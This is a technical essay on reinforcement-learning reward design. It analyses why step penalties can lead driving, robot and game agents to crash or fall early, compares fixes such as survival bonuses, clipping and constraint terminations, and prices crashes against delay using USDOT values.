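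How large a penalty can be before it slows learning depends on whether the task leads the agent towards danger. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), software replaces each unsafe action with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty for choosing the unsafe action. The experiments varied the weight of this penalty. A simulated quadrotor learned to need fewer corrections only with the higher weights, while a pendulum did so with every weight tested. A low weight worked best in a navigation task where an obstacle always lay between the start and the goal, so the most direct actions were usually unsafe. Because the replacement prevents crashes, the experiments show how a penalty affects learning but don't test whether an agent would crash to escape step penalties.

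A large penalty can also cause problems when the episode continues after a collision. In the original version of the Safety Gym task, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues' agent received its full estimated penalty on every step it spent in a hazard. It was still safer than the constrained agents, but it struggled to earn reward. The researchers' theory covers only dangers that end the episode, so the penalty was meant to apply only once.

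Designers often respond to a stationary agent by adding a reward or penalty at each step, but the effect depends on the type of term. Gao and colleagues included their constant step penalty to keep the car moving. However, the car incurs this penalty whether or not it moves, so it only makes ending the episode early slightly more attractive. The car's incentive to move comes from the reward for speed.

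A reward for movement discourages freezing, but it can also encourage useless movement. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the car earns more reward the faster it drives or turns, in either direction, and additional reward for moving towards the exit. It can therefore collect some reward by driving back and forth in the dead end.

### Raising the penalty during training

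Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it as the car improves, to prevent this kind of freezing. But if the reward function also includes per-step penalties, the small initial collision penalty can make crashing early more rewarding than continuing to drive.

Suppose the delivery robot trains on two-minute deliveries while its crash penalty gradually rises from 10 to 100 points. At the start, the break-even length is (10 + 50)/0.1 = 600 steps, or one minute, so crashing immediately scores higher than delivering. Delivering scores higher only once the penalty passes 70. By then the robot may have learned to crash immediately, in which case it will rarely drive far enough to discover that delivering is now better.

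Lowering the step penalty along with the crash penalty avoids this. With an initial step penalty of 0.01, the break-even length is 6,000 steps, five times the length of the delivery. An engineer could also begin with deliveries that take well under a minute and lengthen them as the crash penalty rises.

The estimated penalty in the lava grid also started at zero and grew during training. The method worked there even though the agent lost 0.1 points per step from the beginning. But the agent could earn 1 point at the goal, enough to offset the penalty for ten steps, so crashing early may never have been the best choice. The result therefore doesn't show that the method would work for long trips.

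Cai and Hsu used the large penalty from the start and had their network learn the value of collisions separately, as described in the last section. The network also predicts whether each part of the value is zero, so it doesn't have to produce a small collision value for every harmless situation. The split doesn't change how the reward function ranks trajectories, so if collisions rank too high, the agent will still learn to prefer them. Their experiments don't compare the split with a single value estimate, so its contribution to the results is unknown.

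### Penalties that the agent postpones

The timing of rewards also affects what an agent learns from step penalties. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, a legged robot learned to wait and then run to the target at the last moment, because delaying the penalties for walking improved its score. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, postponing a 10-point penalty by 40 steps reduces it to about 6.7 points.

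The designers responded with a penalty of 1 point for every step on which the robot moved slower than 0.1 metres per second and was more than half a metre from its target. The robot can avoid this penalty by walking, so it doesn't need to fall over. The designers observed that the robot had been waiting and that the penalty fixed this, but they did not measure its behaviour with and without the penalty.

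One experiment compared a robot rewarded for being near the target only during the last second of each episode with one that received this reward at every step. Both trained for the same number of iterations and were then compared on the hardest terrain they could cross in at least 95% of attempts. The robot with the late reward crossed gaps of up to 1.2 metres and climbed out of pits 0.95 metres deep. The robot rewarded at every step managed only 0.65 metres for both gaps and pits, and couldn't reliably find its way around obstacles.

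With a reward at every step, the robot earns less for each moment it spends away from the target, so slowing down before a jump or taking a detour lowers its total. The late reward removes this incentive to hurry without a larger crash penalty. It also makes training less stable, and a different random seed could cause a run to fail. The rewards in this comparison were positive, so it doesn't isolate the effect of accumulated penalties, but it shows that an incentive to hurry can make a robot worse at difficult terrain.

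## Reports from games, traffic simulation and legged robots

Several developers have described agents that crashed or fell early. Their accounts can show that the failure occurs and how the developers explained it, but not how common it is, because people write up striking failures and rarely mention uneventful training runs.

### A wolf that ran into boulders

In 2021, a simple game about a wolf went viral in China, where many social media users saw their own burnout in the animal. A learning program controlled the wolf, which gained 10 points for catching a sheep and lost 0.1 points for each second it took. If it ran into a boulder, it lost 1 point and died. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that during the first 20,000 training iterations the wolves got worse and worse at catching sheep and learned to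 run into the boulder instead.

The wolf loses 0.1 points per second and 1 point for hitting the boulder, so ten seconds without a catch lose as many points as a crash. Catching a sheep earns 10 points, which makes the break-even time (1 + 10)/0.1 = 110 seconds. A wolf that is sure to catch a sheep sooner than that should hunt.

An untrained wolf is not sure to catch anything. Suppose a hunt lasts $t$ seconds and succeeds with probability $s$. Its expected return is $10s - 0.1t$, which beats the −1 for an immediate collision only if

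$$s > \frac{t}{100} - 0.1.$$

A 20-second hunt must succeed more than one time in ten to score higher on average than hitting the boulder, and a 60-second hunt must succeed more than half the time. As the wolf learns to hit the boulder, it hunts less and has fewer chances to discover that catching sheep is rewarded.

One of the designers, who goes by Sdust, blamed too little training. After the team trained the wolf for longer, it learned to catch sheep. More training would not have fixed a reward function that made hitting the boulder the best option, so the main cause was probably incomplete learning. The evidence is thin, because ChinAI is summarizing a Chinese article about the designer's account, gives no catch rates, and doesn't say whether the rewards stayed the same during the longer training.

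### A ring road in a traffic simulator

The traffic project in *Reward Redesign*, mentioned earlier, is a more plausible example of a wrong ranking. An agent drives a car on a ring road in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. It loses about 0.5 points per step over 5,000 steps, but only 1 point for a collision. The speed penalty grows with the square of the difference between each following vehicle's speed and a target of 15 metres per second. Every term is a penalty, so the best possible reward for a step is zero.

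The project's first problem was that the agent relied on SUMO's own safety checks, which replace any speed command that would cause a collision. The agent learned to command an acceleration of about 1.5 m/s² almost all the time and let SUMO do the braking. In one evaluation, SUMO changed the agent's command in 4,829 of 4,872 steps. Three learning algorithms arrived at some version of this policy.

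The developer then switched the checks off and added three protections: a penalty for getting closer than 5 metres to the car in front, automatic emergency braking below 2.5 metres, and the 1-point collision penalty. The agent now collided. The developer noted that the braking system checked only a tenth of a second ahead, too little to catch a fast approach. At 3 m/s², the brakes can cancel a closing speed of at most about 3.9 metres per second within 2.5 metres, so an agent that kept accelerating could approach too fast for them to prevent a collision.

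The proximity penalty may have made the problem worse. It is 2.5 points at a gap of 2.5 metres and rises to 10 points at contact. Unless the code scales it down, the agent loses more points in a single step at 2.5 metres than it does for the collision.

The next attempt combined a Lagrange multiplier with a safety layer that limited the car's acceleration, but the agent still collided. The multiplier penalized bad spacing rather than collisions, so it added another penalty that the agent could end by colliding.

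The developer then identified the reward function as the cause. An agent that crashes at step 100 loses 1 point but avoids about 2,450 points of penalties over the remaining 4,900 steps. The crash penalty equals the penalties accumulated over two steps, or a fifth of a second.

Without discounting, even excellent driving would not have changed this. To lose less than 1 point over 5,000 steps, the agent would have to lose less than 0.0002 per step on average. Counting only the speed penalty, each of the three following vehicles would have to stay within about 0.08 metres per second of the target speed. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying within about 0.6 metres per second would be enough. A skilled agent might then score higher by continuing to drive, and the early crashes could partly reflect unfinished learning, as with the wolf.

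The developer also tried reporting each collision as a truncation. *Reward Redesign* dismisses this as extra complexity that leaves the incentive problem in place, but gives no results. In principle, truncation does stop the agent from escaping later penalties by crashing, because the learning algorithm still includes them in its value estimate after a collision. A humanoid robot project described below uses a similar method successfully.

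The solution the developer settled on makes every reward non-negative, following EnduRL, another project on the same driving problem. If $J$ is the total cost of a step before scaling and $J_{\max}$ the largest possible cost, the new reward is

$$r = \frac{J_{\max} - J}{J_{\max}}.$$

Perfect driving earns 1 per step, while the worst driving and collisions both earn 0. An agent that crashes now loses future reward instead of avoiding further penalties.

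### Whether a fixed penalty could have worked

A fixed collision penalty can be large enough to make crashing score worse than driving on, as the finite bounds in the section on theorems suggest. The size needed does depend on episode length and reward scale, which is why *Reward Redesign* claims that no fixed penalty can robustly fix the problem. With four vehicles, $J_{\max}$ is 875.9, so the old reward function can deduct at most 8.759 points per step, or 43,795 points over 5,000 steps. Any larger collision penalty makes an immediate crash score lower than the worst possible full episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty above 875.9 is enough for any episode length.

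The non-negative reward works much like a fixed penalty. It adds a survival bonus of 8.759 points per step to the old reward, then divides the total by 8.759. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, that bonus creates the same incentive as a one-time penalty of 875.9 points.

The code calculates $J_{\max}$ from the number of vehicles, which is a practical advantage. With 20 vehicles and the same discount factor, the required penalty rises to about 4,476, so a fixed value chosen for fewer vehicles would be too small. But the code could also calculate a collision penalty from the same formula.

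The new reward also has drawbacks. A step that used to lose 0.5 points now earns 0.943, and a perfect step earns 1, so most of the reward comes from staying on the road. If the software treats the time limit as a termination, a crash in the last few steps loses almost no reward.

The change in sign also cannot explain why an agent would stop relying on SUMO's brakes. The developer recommended switching SUMO's safety checks back on and argued that positive rewards would then encourage better driving. If the checks prevent collisions, all episodes have the same length, and adding a constant to every step's reward does not change how policies rank. Any improvement would have to come from how the algorithm learns.

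This is one developer's diagnosis. The best evidence for it is a remark that the same safety layer and Lagrange multiplier worked after the redesign, but the current version also limits the size of the gap. *Reward Redesign* doesn't report a run that changed only the size of the collision penalty.

### Robots that fall early in training

A legged robot that can't walk yet may get a higher total reward by falling and ending the episode, because it earns little and its jerky movements incur penalties for torque, energy and lack of smoothness.

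Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026), in *AGILE*, NVIDIA's guide and software for training humanoid robots, treat this as a known fault. They write that if the average episode length collapses to near zero, the agent has become "suicidal" because continuing has a lower expected return than ending the episode. Their immediate fix is a larger penalty for falling, but they warn that this penalty needs tuning for each task and can stop working as the estimated values change during training.

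*RuN* (2025), another humanoid project, gives the robot 1 point for each step it stays up and deducts 200 for a fall. It also deducts 2 points per step for each joint outside its allowed range. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fall penalty outweighs a steady net loss only if that loss is below 2 points per step. A robot with two joints stuck out of range has a net loss of 3 points per step, before any reward for walking, so it would score higher by falling at once. A trained robot will rarely be in that position, but an untrained one might.

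As with the delivery robot, if the penalty for falling is large enough, even a robot that is certain to fall scores higher by falling later, so it has an incentive to stay up long enough to learn something. The designer must calculate the penalty using the largest loss that occurs in training, including any penalties added later.

Zhao and colleagues replace the fixed penalty with one based on the robot's own value estimates. When an episode ends in a fall, they change the last reward to

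$$\hat r_T = r_T + \gamma\,\hat v(s_T) - \sigma,$$

where $\hat v(s_T)$ is the estimated value of the final state. The second term makes ending the episode worth as much as continuing, and $\sigma$ makes it worse by a set amount. They use $\sigma = 5$ for every task, after rescaling the rewards to a standard size. Because each estimate builds on the next, the deduction can accumulate to 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500 points.

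They compared this method with a hand-tuned penalty on a task in which a fallen humanoid has to stand up, using five runs of each. With this method, more episodes reached the time limit without a failure, and the runs differed less from one another. The comparison covers only one robot and one task, and reaching the time limit doesn't prove that the robot stood up.

The method also depends on accurate value estimates. An error in the estimate for a final state enters the training targets and can then affect later estimates. Zhao and colleagues advise reducing $\sigma$ or fixing the underlying reward if the estimation error grows after an engineer switches the method on.

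Another of their remedies, a "virtual harness", leaves the reward function unchanged and applies simulated forces that hold the robot upright and weaken over the first 2,000 training iterations. In five runs on a walking task, robots with the harness got through the initial period of negative rewards faster and ended with higher rewards than robots without it. The harness helps while the robot is still learning, but it can't correct a reward function under which falling still earns the most total reward once the robot can walk.

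### Survival bonuses and hesitant robots

Many projects add a survival bonus. Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision*, trained a four-legged robot to cross stairs, gaps and stepping stones using a single camera. They penalized energy use, sudden changes in foot force, dragging feet and collisions, and added 1 point per step for survival. Their stated purpose was to prioritize survival over following commands in difficult situations, which differs from offsetting penalties.

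The bonus offsets penalties only up to its own size. The robot earns up to 2.45 points per step for following a command to walk at 0.35 metres per second. If it drifts backwards at 0.2 metres per second instead, it loses 1.4 points per step, which the one-point bonus reduces to a net loss of 0.4. A robot that can't yet do better would still gain by ending the episode.

A larger bonus would prevent this but make the robot more cautious. A robot that stands still in front of a gap earns the bonus of 1 point per step, while one that crosses and walks on earns 3.45. If a failed attempt ends the episode at once, trying to cross is better whenever it succeeds more than 29% of the time. With a bonus of 10, it would have to succeed more than 80% of the time.

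A similar trade-off appears in robot hands, where the failure is a dropped object. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) describes a task in which a hand turns a cube to a target orientation. The hand receives a penalty based on the cube's distance from the desired position and a constant bonus while it holds the cube. The episode ends when the cube is more than 20 centimetres from that position. If the bonus were too small, dropping the cube could score higher than holding it out of position.

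Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Light-Loco-Parkour* that a 90-centimetre humanoid trained from scratch tended to stop in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling. Their reward function has no explicit survival bonus, but a robot that stands still can earn up to 3.1 points per step for staying upright and not turning. A robot that also follows the commanded speed can earn up to 5.1. By the same calculation as before, trying to cross is better only if it succeeds more than about 61% of the time.

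The robot can't measure its position, so they couldn't reward it for approaching a goal. Instead they added 1.5 points for every step on which its forward speed is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. This lowers the threshold to about 47%. The wide range also lets the robot slow down at an obstacle without losing the bonus, as long as it stays above 0.3 times the commanded speed.

### Clipping and multiplying

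Another common remedy is to set a step's total reward to zero whenever it is negative. LeggedGym-Ex, a training framework for legged robots, has an option for this called only_positive_rewards, which its *legged robot config* lists as on by default. With the option on, no step can lower the return, so a robot can't gain by ending the episode.

Clipping also hides differences between bad actions. A step that earns 1 point for speed gets a reward of zero whether it loses 1.5 points or 15 in penalties. If every step's total is below zero before clipping, the robot gets no signal that it is improving, and falling scores the same as staying up. This is most likely early in training, when the robot most needs that signal.

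Clipping can even encourage violent movements. Suppose a robot earns 2 points for speed on each of four steps and incurs 4 points of penalties in total. If it makes four mild jerks that spread the penalties evenly, each step earns 1 point and the total is 4. If it makes one hard jerk that incurs all the penalties on a single step, clipping raises that step's reward from −2 to 0, and the total is 6. Without clipping, both totals would be 4.

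A designer can also multiply the terms instead of adding them. Ordonez-Apraez, Agudo and colleagues (2021), in *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples*, trained a simulated two-legged robot and a simulated four-legged one with the reward

$$r = r_S\left(1 - \frac{\text{power}}{\text{maximum power}}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\text{torque}}{\text{maximum torque}}\right).$$

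Here $r_S$ is 1 while the robot stays close to a reference motion. Otherwise it is 0 and the episode ends. A robot at half its maximum power and half its maximum torque earns 0.25 per step. High effort can reduce the reward to zero but not below, so continuing an episode never lowers its score.

Unlike clipping, multiplication still gives moderate effort a higher reward than high effort. However, one low factor reduces the effect of the others. Raising the power factor from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.5 to the reward when the torque factor is 1, but only 0.05 when the torque factor is 0.1. A robot with a low torque factor therefore gains little from saving power until it has reduced its torque.

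The reward also contains no term for speed. The reference motion moves forward at the desired speed, and a robot that departs too far from that speed ends its episode and forfeits the remaining reward. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) had used a similar incentive in *DeepMimic* to teach simulated characters cartwheels and spin kicks. A character that fell earned nothing for the rest of the episode. The researchers found this early termination critical for learning fast, acrobatic movements. Early termination deters falling only because imitating the movement earns positive rewards.

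### Ending the reward instead of charging a penalty

*CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) goes further and replaces most of the penalties with constraints on torque, joint speed, contact force and style. Each violation reduces the current reward and all future rewards, as if the episode had ended with some probability $\delta$. The simulation continues, so the robot can learn to recover.

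The probability grows with the size of the violation:

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\min\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\right).$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations. The designer sets $p_i^{\max}$, the highest probability for that limit. It is 1 for collisions of the body or knees and for excessive foot forces. For the other limits it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can explore at first but must obey them more strictly later.

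Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step with a discount factor of 0.99, for a discounted total of 100. If it violates a constraint on every step with $\delta = 0.05$, the total drops to about 16. With $\delta = 0.25$, it drops to about 3.

This works only if the rewards are positive, as Chane-Sane and colleagues assume. If the robot lost 1 point per step instead, the same violation would improve its return from −100 to about −16. It would learn to break the constraints for the same reason the car on the ring road learned to crash. They note that a designer can make the rewards positive by adding a constant, which is another survival bonus.

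Ending the reward completely at every violation failed in their experiments, and the robot earned a total reward of zero. Their four-legged robot had more than 60 constraints, and an untrained robot constantly violates some of them. With graded termination probabilities, it earned about 683 on flat ground in simulation and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time, averaged over four runs. A competing constrained method earned about 593 and exceeded a limit 8% of the time. The real robot also climbed stairs and a high platform.

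The designer still has to choose $p_i^{\max}$. A high value enforces a limit strictly but can make the robot too cautious to explore, while a low value allows more violations. The formula also counts only the worst violation at each step. If a robot badly exceeds one torque limit, slightly exceeding ten others doesn't increase the penalty, so the method, like clipping, treats some bad actions the same as worse ones.

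Chen and colleagues use random termination to give their humanoid time to regain its balance. When it tilts more than 63 degrees, the episode ends with a probability of 1% per step, so the robot has an average of 100 steps, or two seconds, to recover. Episodes also end when the robot leaves the training area or moves a joint faster than 50 radians per second, but the researchers treat these endings as truncations so that the robot can't use them to escape penalties.

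## What a crash is worth in hours of delay

A crash penalty can be large enough to prevent deliberate crashes and still allow far too much risk. Suppose the delivery robot's crash penalty rises from 100 to 300 points. A five-minute delivery returns −250 and an immediate crash returns −300, so the robot no longer gains by crashing on purpose. Now suppose a shortcut saves 30 seconds, or 30 points. If the robot crashes just before the door, it loses 350 points, made up of the 300-point penalty and the 50 points it would have earned for the delivery. The shortcut therefore scores higher on average as long as it raises the chance of such a crash by less than 30/350, or about one in 12, and few people would accept a risk close to that to get a parcel half a minute sooner.

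The ratio $P/c$ is the number of steps of delay that lose as many points as one crash, here 3,000 steps, or five minutes. It largely determines which risks are worth taking. To defend a particular ratio, a designer needs evidence of how people weigh crashes against time.

### Putting every term in money

Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money. A trip's score would be the change it causes in expected net profit, added up over everyone it affects. Because all the terms would share a unit, the designer would not have to tune weights. For outcomes without a market price, the designer would estimate what people are willing to pay. Money is a common unit of reward in stock trading and tax collection, but they knew of no one who had used it as the objective for a self-driving car.

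Some outcomes are hard to compare because they have no obvious common unit. Breaking a traffic law, for example, can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison. The value of a partial trip is also unclear. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, while another cancels half its trips and completes the rest. A reward proportional to distance would be the same for both, but Knox and colleagues would much rather commute with the second.

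Prices can also overlap. If a reward function has one term for collisions and another for repairs, it may count the same dent twice.

The result also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. A fare moves from the passenger to the company, so it cancels out in a sum over everyone. A company that counted only its own profit would include the fare and leave out any harm to pedestrians that it didn't have to pay for.

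### What a statistical life measures

Governments put prices on death, injury and delay to decide which roads and safety rules are worth their cost. Knox and colleagues cite the US Department of Transportation's (USDOT) value of a statistical life, which was $11.6 million for 2020. The current figure in USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million for 2025. The department adjusts the figure for changes in prices and real incomes.

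USDOT's *Departmental guidance* (2021) bases the value of a statistical life on what people will pay to reduce a risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay 142 dollars to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay 14.2 million dollars to prevent one expected death. The name is misleading because the figure is not the price of anyone's life, nor does it measure what any of them would accept in exchange for certain death.

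A reward function does not include that limit. Expected return multiplies the crash penalty by the probability of a crash, so the penalty per unit of probability is the same for a tiny risk as for a certain crash. The official value can therefore support accepting a small risk to save time, but it cannot justify a deliberate fatal crash, however long the delay.

USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* bases the value of travel time on a percentage of hourly income. In 2023 dollars, USDOT (2024) recommends 19.40 dollars per person-hour for personal travel, 33.50 for business travel and 21.10 for the usual mix of the two. It recommends 38.80 for time spent waiting or standing, so an hour spent waiting at the kerb for a late taxi is valued at twice an hour of personal travel spent sitting in traffic.

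These figures are national averages, so they don't vary with a passenger's income. A self-driving car that valued each passenger's time by income would expose pedestrians to more risk whenever it carried someone rich.

### From dollars to time steps

USDOT's 2024 guidance states all its values in 2023 dollars, so its crash and time figures can go into one calculation. The average car carries 1.52 people, which makes an hour of its time worth 21.10 × 1.52 = 32.07 dollars. An hour contains 36,000 steps of 0.1 seconds, so the penalty per step is

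$$c = \frac{32.07}{36{,}000} \approx 0.000891 \text{ dollars}.$$

A fatal crash counts as 14,806,000 dollars. This is more than one statistical life (13.2 million in 2023 dollars) because the average fatal crash kills 1.09 people and injures others. Dividing by the penalty per step gives

$$\frac{P}{c} = \frac{14{,}806{,}000}{0.000891} \approx 16.6 \text{ billion steps}.$$

A crash that only damages property counts as 9,500 dollars:

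$$\frac{P}{c} = \frac{9{,}500}{0.000891} \approx 10.7 \text{ million steps}.$$

| Crash | Value in dollars | Equivalent delay for one average car | Steps of 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage only | 9,500 | 296 hours (12 days) | 10.7 million |
| Injury | 329,500 | 10,274 hours (14 months) | 370 million |
| Fatal | 14,806,000 | 461,600 hours (53 years) | 16.6 billion |

At these rates, saving 30 seconds is worth about 27 cents. The delivery robot in the opening example added a one in 12 chance of a crash, but 27 cents justifies adding at most a one in 35,500 chance of a damage-only crash or a one in 55 million chance of a fatal crash.

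Other reasonable inputs change the ratios, but not by enough to close that gap. For a person driving alone on a personal trip, a damage-only crash equals 490 hours of delay instead of 296. In *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration estimates that the average non-injury truck or bus crash costs about 49,000 dollars, five times the general figure. That amount includes the cost of the congestion a crash causes, so a designer who uses it should not count other drivers' delay again.

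The ratio between the value of a statistical life and the value of an hour of travel time has stayed fairly stable. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) uses $13.7 million per life and $21.80 per hour, both in 2024 dollars. Caltrans (2026), California's transportation department, lists the hourly figure as the value for personal travel. At these values, one statistical life equals about 628,000 person-hours, 8% fewer than with the 2023 values for personal travel.

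Published driving rewards penalize crashes far less relative to delay. In the roundabout task described earlier, the penalty for a collision equals the penalty for ten seconds of standing still. LeTS-Drive has the highest ratio of the audited functions, with a collision equivalent to about 39 minutes at its average speed. The official ratio for a damage-only crash is more than 450 times as high. This comparison understates the gap, because LeTS-Drive drives through crowds and many of its collisions would be with pedestrians. USDOT values a "possible injury", the mildest injury on the scale police use, at 118,000 dollars, or about 3,700 hours of delay for the average car.

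### Using official prices in a reward function

If the delivery robot's time were worth as much as a car's, a step penalty of 0.1 points would require a crash penalty of about 1.07 million points to cover property damage alone. The designer could instead keep the crash penalty at 100 points and reduce the step penalty to less than 0.00001 points. Either way, the robot may learn slowly or stop moving, as in some of the training experiments described earlier.

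A single penalty for every collision also ignores large differences in severity. Suppose one crash in 1,000 is fatal and the rest cause only damage. The average crash then costs about $24,300, and the fatal one accounts for 61% of the total, so a reward function that priced every crash as damage-only would leave out most of the harm.

FMCSA uses a finer scale that counts a minor injury as 0.3% of the value of a statistical life and a critical one as 59.3%, before adding medical and other economic costs. At the 2023 value, a minor injury is equivalent to $39,600, or 51 days of delay for the average car. A simulator would have to estimate how badly each collision hurts someone to use this scale, but many register only that contact occurred.

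Discounting can shrink a carefully priced crash penalty to a small fraction of its value. USDOT discounts future costs by 7% a year, which reduces a cost five minutes away by less than one part in a million. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1-second step, a $14.8 million penalty for a fatal crash is worth about $36,000 when the crash is one minute away.

### Whether harm to people should have a price

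The argument for a finite exchange rate starts from trades people already make. Anyone who drives to work accepts some risk of killing or being killed to save time, and public agencies make the same trade openly. In USDOT's worked example, a new bridge or underpass at a railway crossing saves 1,000 cars a day a two-minute wait, worth $403,155 a year, and prevents seven deaths per decade, worth $9.59 million a year. The department adds the two amounts. Safety makes up most of the total, but the delay would count for as much as the deaths if each car waited about 48 minutes instead of two.

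It is hard to avoid setting a finite exchange rate between minor damage and delay. If a scrape costs 200 dollars to repair, it is equivalent to about six hours of delay for the average car. Brushing against a bollard is therefore better than blocking a narrow street all day.

Opponents object that such a rate allows many small time savings to offset a death. At the official values, saving one minute on each of 28 million car trips is worth as much as preventing one fatal crash. A company with a large fleet could therefore program its cars to drive slightly faster, expect one more fatal crash, and count the change as neutral. With more trips, the time saved would outweigh the crash, just as the delivery robot's accumulated step penalties outweigh its crash penalty.

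The people who save time may also be different from the people who die in crashes. Willingness to pay measures what people would give up to reduce their own risk. USDOT's guidance cites an estimate that only 10% of light-vehicle crash costs fall on anyone other than the people who choose to make the trip. But a delivery robot carries nobody, so any injury it causes is to someone else.

One alternative is to rank safety strictly above everything else. *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021) tests a "rulebook", a set of driving rules ordered by priority. Experts wrote the 14 rules, which include avoiding collisions, keeping a distance from pedestrians and staying in the lane. The rulebook compares two drives by the most important rule each one breaks, and the drive that breaks the less important rule ranks higher. If that rule is the same for both, the drive with the milder breach ranks higher. A drive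 with a collision therefore always ranks below one without, however slow or uncomfortable the collision-free drive is.

The experiment compared this rulebook with the judgments of 65 people who had driving experience. They watched 1,682 different pairs of simulated drives, each pair through the same traffic, and chose the more reasonable drive. In one scenario, two statistical models trained on their choices, a logistic regression and a random forest, ranked hitting a pedestrian above hitting a vehicle, while the rulebook ranked them the other way. Although about 14% of the pairs contained a collision, weights learned from data are not guaranteed to put safety first.

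Another pair of drives is evidence against strict priority. One drive slightly broke a more important rule, and the other badly broke a less important one. The second ranked higher under the rulebook, but every annotator preferred the first. *The Reasonable Crowd* suggests ignoring breaches of an important rule below some threshold, and the designer could learn that threshold from such data. We can't tell from the study how people weigh harm against time, because speed is hard to judge from a simulated video and the images didn't always show clearly whether a collision had occurred.

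### Why strict priority can forbid driving

A rulebook of this kind compares complete drives, whose outcomes are already known. A safe arrival and a parked car both avoid a collision, so a lower-priority rule about reaching the destination can rank driving higher. But a real car has to choose before the outcome is known. If any probability of hitting someone outweighs any delay, the car will never leave, because even a trip with a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision ranks below staying parked.

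Strict priority therefore leaves no indifference point below a success probability of 1. This violates an axiom of utility theory that Knox and colleagues rely on, and no finite crash penalty can reproduce this ranking at every level of risk.

Supporters of priority can instead limit the probability of a collision, as the constrained methods described earlier do. This permits driving, but does not reward the car for being safer than the limit requires.

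Choosing the limit also puts a price on a crash, though less visibly. Suppose a fleet allows one fatal crash per million trips, and halving that rate would make every trip a minute longer. Preventing one fatal crash would take two million extra minutes, or about 33,000 hours of car time, worth 1.07 million dollars. A designer who rejects the stricter limit has valued a fatal crash at less than a tenth of the official figure.

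A designer could combine the two approaches by forbidding any maneuver likely to injure someone and pricing the small risks of ordinary driving in money. The ban would rule out deliberate crashes into people regardless of how much delay had accumulated, and the official values would apply only to the small risks they were meant for. Damage to property could keep a finite price throughout, so a car stuck in a narrow street could still choose the scrape.

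## How to check which trajectories a reward function prefers

A designer can find out whether a reward function favors an early crash before training anything. The work is mostly addition:

1. Write down the step length, the time limit, everything that can end an episode and the discount factor used in training. For each ending, note whether the software treats it as a termination or a truncation.
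2. Multiply each per-step term by the number of steps in the longest allowed episode.
3. Add up the rewards for an early crash, a late crash, an idle episode, a short success and a long success.
4. Rank these trajectories by return and compare the order with the one people want.
5. Calculate the break-even length and compare it with the longest task.
6. Repeat the comparison with risky outcomes and with the training discount.

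Knox and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the details in the first step, partly because writing them down may show the designer something new.

### A household robot

Suppose a household robot carries objects from room to room and takes 20 control steps a second. On each step it loses 0.05 points for time, 0.02 for energy and 0.03 for jerky movement. It loses 200 points for a fall, which ends the episode, and gains 20 for completing the task. Episodes last at most 180 seconds, or 3,600 steps.

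No per-step term looks large, since the fall penalty is 4,000 times the biggest of them. Over a full episode, the robot loses 180 points for time, 72 for energy and 108 for jerky movement. Each total is still smaller than the fall penalty, but together they come to 360. An idle robot loses points only for time, so the five trajectories have these returns:

| Trajectory | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
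| Success in 60 seconds | 20 − 120 | −100 |
| Idling to the time limit | −180 | −180 |
| Fall after 1 second | −2 − 200 | −202 |
| Success in 120 seconds | 20 − 240 | −220 |
| Fall after 60 seconds | −120 − 200 | −320 |

A two-minute success ranks below standing still for three minutes and below falling over in the first second. Only the late fall ranks lower.

The break-even length is (200 + 20)/0.1 = 2,200 steps, or 110 seconds. Idling outranks success on any task that takes more than 100 seconds. If a task takes two minutes, the one-minute success isn't available, so the robot's best option is to stand still. But if the robot also used energy to keep its balance, idling would return −252 and its best option would be to fall early.

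### Comparing repairs

A success that takes the full 180 seconds returns 20 − 360 = −340, so the fall penalty must exceed 340 points for an immediate fall to score lower. A penalty that large stops the robot from falling on purpose, but the robot would then stand still, because idling returns −180.

Raising the success reward from 20 to 200 points corrects both rankings without changing the fall penalty. The 180-second success then returns −160, just above idling. However, the larger reward also gives the robot more reason to take risks. Suppose a failed attempt at a one-minute task ends in a fall after 30 seconds, for a return of −260. With the original reward function, attempting the task scores higher on average than idling if the robot succeeds more than half the time. With the larger success reward, it needs to succeed only about 24% of the time.

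Dividing the three per-step penalties by ten works better. A 180-second success then returns −16, idling −18 and an early fall about −200, which is the right order. The robot must succeed about 88% of the time before attempting the one-minute task scores higher than idling. That threshold may still be too low for a robot in someone's home. To raise it to 99%, the designer would have to increase the fall penalty to about 2,590 points, and large penalties can slow learning.

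### Repeating the check with the training discount

The original reward function ranks the trajectories differently at each common discount factor:

| Trajectory | No discounting | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in 60 seconds | −100 | −95 | −64 | −10 |
| Idling to the time limit | −180 | −151 | −49 | −5 |
| Fall after 1 second | −202 | −202 | −198 | −167 |
| Success in 120 seconds | −220 | −198 | −89 | −10 |
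| Fall after 60 seconds | −320 | −290 | −130 | −10 |

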